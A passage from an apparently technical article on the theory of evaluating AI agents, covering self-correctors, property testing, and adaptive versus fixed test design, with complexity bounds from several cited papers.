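Computer scientists call such a procedure a self-corrector and originally developed it for testing programs. Talwar turns it into an evaluation method. The evaluator first works out corrected answers to the test questions and compares them with the known answers. If the two agree on enough questions, the function the agent mostly follows is the right one. The evaluator then asks the agent new questions and counts how often its direct answer differs from the corrected one, which gives the error rate. The evaluator doesn't need to know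 the correct answers to the new questions.

For parity functions of d bits, this takes on the order of d/α² questions with known answers and about as many without known answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. If all 2^d inputs are equally likely, outputs on the test set alone would be nearly useless. The method reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of runs, since every corrected answer requires at least two queries. For an agent that works on each task for an hour, the extra runs are worthwhile only if correct answers are very hard to get.

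The method assumes that the correct answers follow a simple rule, and it assumes nothing about the agent. An assumption about the task may be easier to justify, because the evaluator usually knows more about the task than about the agent. But self-correctors exist mainly for algebraic functions, and nobody has an equivalent of adding r for a task such as repairing a program. The closest common practice that Talwar mentions is shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions, which significantly lowered models' scores on several benchmarks.

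### Where reacting to answers provably helps

Adaptive testing helps more when results vary. Researchers have measured how much it helps in property testing, where the aim is to decide whether an unknown function has a certain property or differs from every function that has it on at least a share ε of inputs. The evaluator can ignore near misses, which lack the property but fall below that threshold. Certification required so many tests because it had to rule them out.

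Some of the gains in this field come from choosing tests well, without adapting them to earlier answers. In *Active Property Testing*, Balcan, Blais and colleagues study evaluators who choose which inputs to query from a large random pool. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent's successes fall into at most d separate ranges of task length. The evaluator picks pairs of tasks with almost the same length and counts how often the agent passes one and fails the other. With d ranges there are at most 2d boundaries, so the two results should rarely differ.

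The number of tests grows with 1/ε⁴ but doesn't depend on d. An evaluator who runs every task in the order it is drawn needs at least on the order of √d tests, because two lengths are rarely close together in a small sample. Finding all the ranges takes on the order of d tests. The evaluator can choose every pair beforehand, so a fixed test achieves the full saving. The saving is mostly theoretical, though. If ε is 10%, 1/ε⁴ is 10,000, so with only a few dozen ranges, finding them all would probably take fewer tests.

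For other properties, choosing tests from such a pool does not help. Suppose an agent's success depends on only one of n yes/no conditions, such as whether it has internet access. Balcan and colleagues prove that distinguishing this agent from one with a random pattern of successes takes on the order of log n tests, whether or not the evaluator can choose among the random tasks. Identifying the condition also takes on the order of log n tests.

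In a related problem, an evaluator wants to determine whether an agent's success depends on at most k of many conditions. The evaluator can construct any task but doesn't know how often each kind of task occurs in use. According to *Testable Testing* (2026), the number of tests must grow exponentially with k if they are fixed in advance, but it grows only as a power of k if the evaluator chooses each test based on earlier results.

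An adaptive evaluator can start with one task that the agent passes and one that it fails. If the tasks differ in 200 conditions, switching half of them and running the agent again narrows the search to 100, and about eight such steps find a condition that matters. A fixed test can't do this, because which half to switch next depends on the last result. But if the evaluator knows how often each kind of task occurs, a fixed test needs only about k^1.5 queries, and the exponential gap between adaptive and fixed tests disappears.

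Adaptive testing can also avoid the growth shown in the rare-failure table, where ruling out a failure rate ten times smaller takes ten times as many tests. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) analyses a greedy method for identifying an unknown program from its answers. The number of answers the method needs depends on how probable the true program seemed at the start, not on the failure rate the user will tolerate. This result assumes realizability, meaning that the true program is among the hypotheses considered, and an unforeseen fault in an agent would violate that assumption.

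The clearest measurements of the benefit of adaptivity come from a problem about random choices. Suppose an agent has to pick one of n customers for a spot check, and the evaluator wants to know whether it favours some of them. The evaluator can watch it pick many times from the full list or from shorter lists. Theorists call a pick from a shorter list a conditional sample. *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (Kamath, 2026) completes the comparison between fixed and adaptive lists. The table shows how the number of picks needed grows with n for fixed ε, ignoring smaller factors.

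| Question | Full list only | Shorter lists, fixed beforehand | Shorter lists, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is every customer equally likely? | √n | log n | does not grow |
| Do two agents choose with the same probabilities? | n^(2/3) | log n | log log n |

For a million customers, √n is 1,000, n^(2/3) is 10,000, log₂ n is about 20 and log₂ log₂ n is about 4. For both questions, shortening the list saves more picks than reacting to earlier picks.

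Adaptive lists help because the evaluator can base each new list on the agent's earlier picks. After the agent picks a customer from the full list, the evaluator can offer it a choice between that customer and another chosen at random. A fair agent picks each half the time. If the agent has favourites, its first pick was probably one of them, and it will keep picking that customer.

An evaluator who writes all the lists beforehand doesn't know whom to include. In the hardest cases, the agent picks only from a secret group, whose size may be any power of two from 2 up to n. A list is informative only if it contains a few members of that group. A list of the right length for one group size is too short or too long for most others, so the evaluator has to try about log n lengths.

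Kamath also points out that a single round of adaptivity is enough to answer the first question about as efficiently as possible. The tests could therefore be run in two batches, each in parallel, with little of the usual waiting for results. He does not know how many rounds the second question requires.

These results assume that shortening the list doesn't change the relative chances of the remaining customers. This may not hold for a language model, whose choice can depend on the list's order and length. The savings also apply only to single questions about the agent's choices. *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026) proves that estimating every customer's probability, with a total error of ε, takes on the order of n/ε² picks even with adaptive lists. Watching the agent choose from the full list takes no more picks than that.
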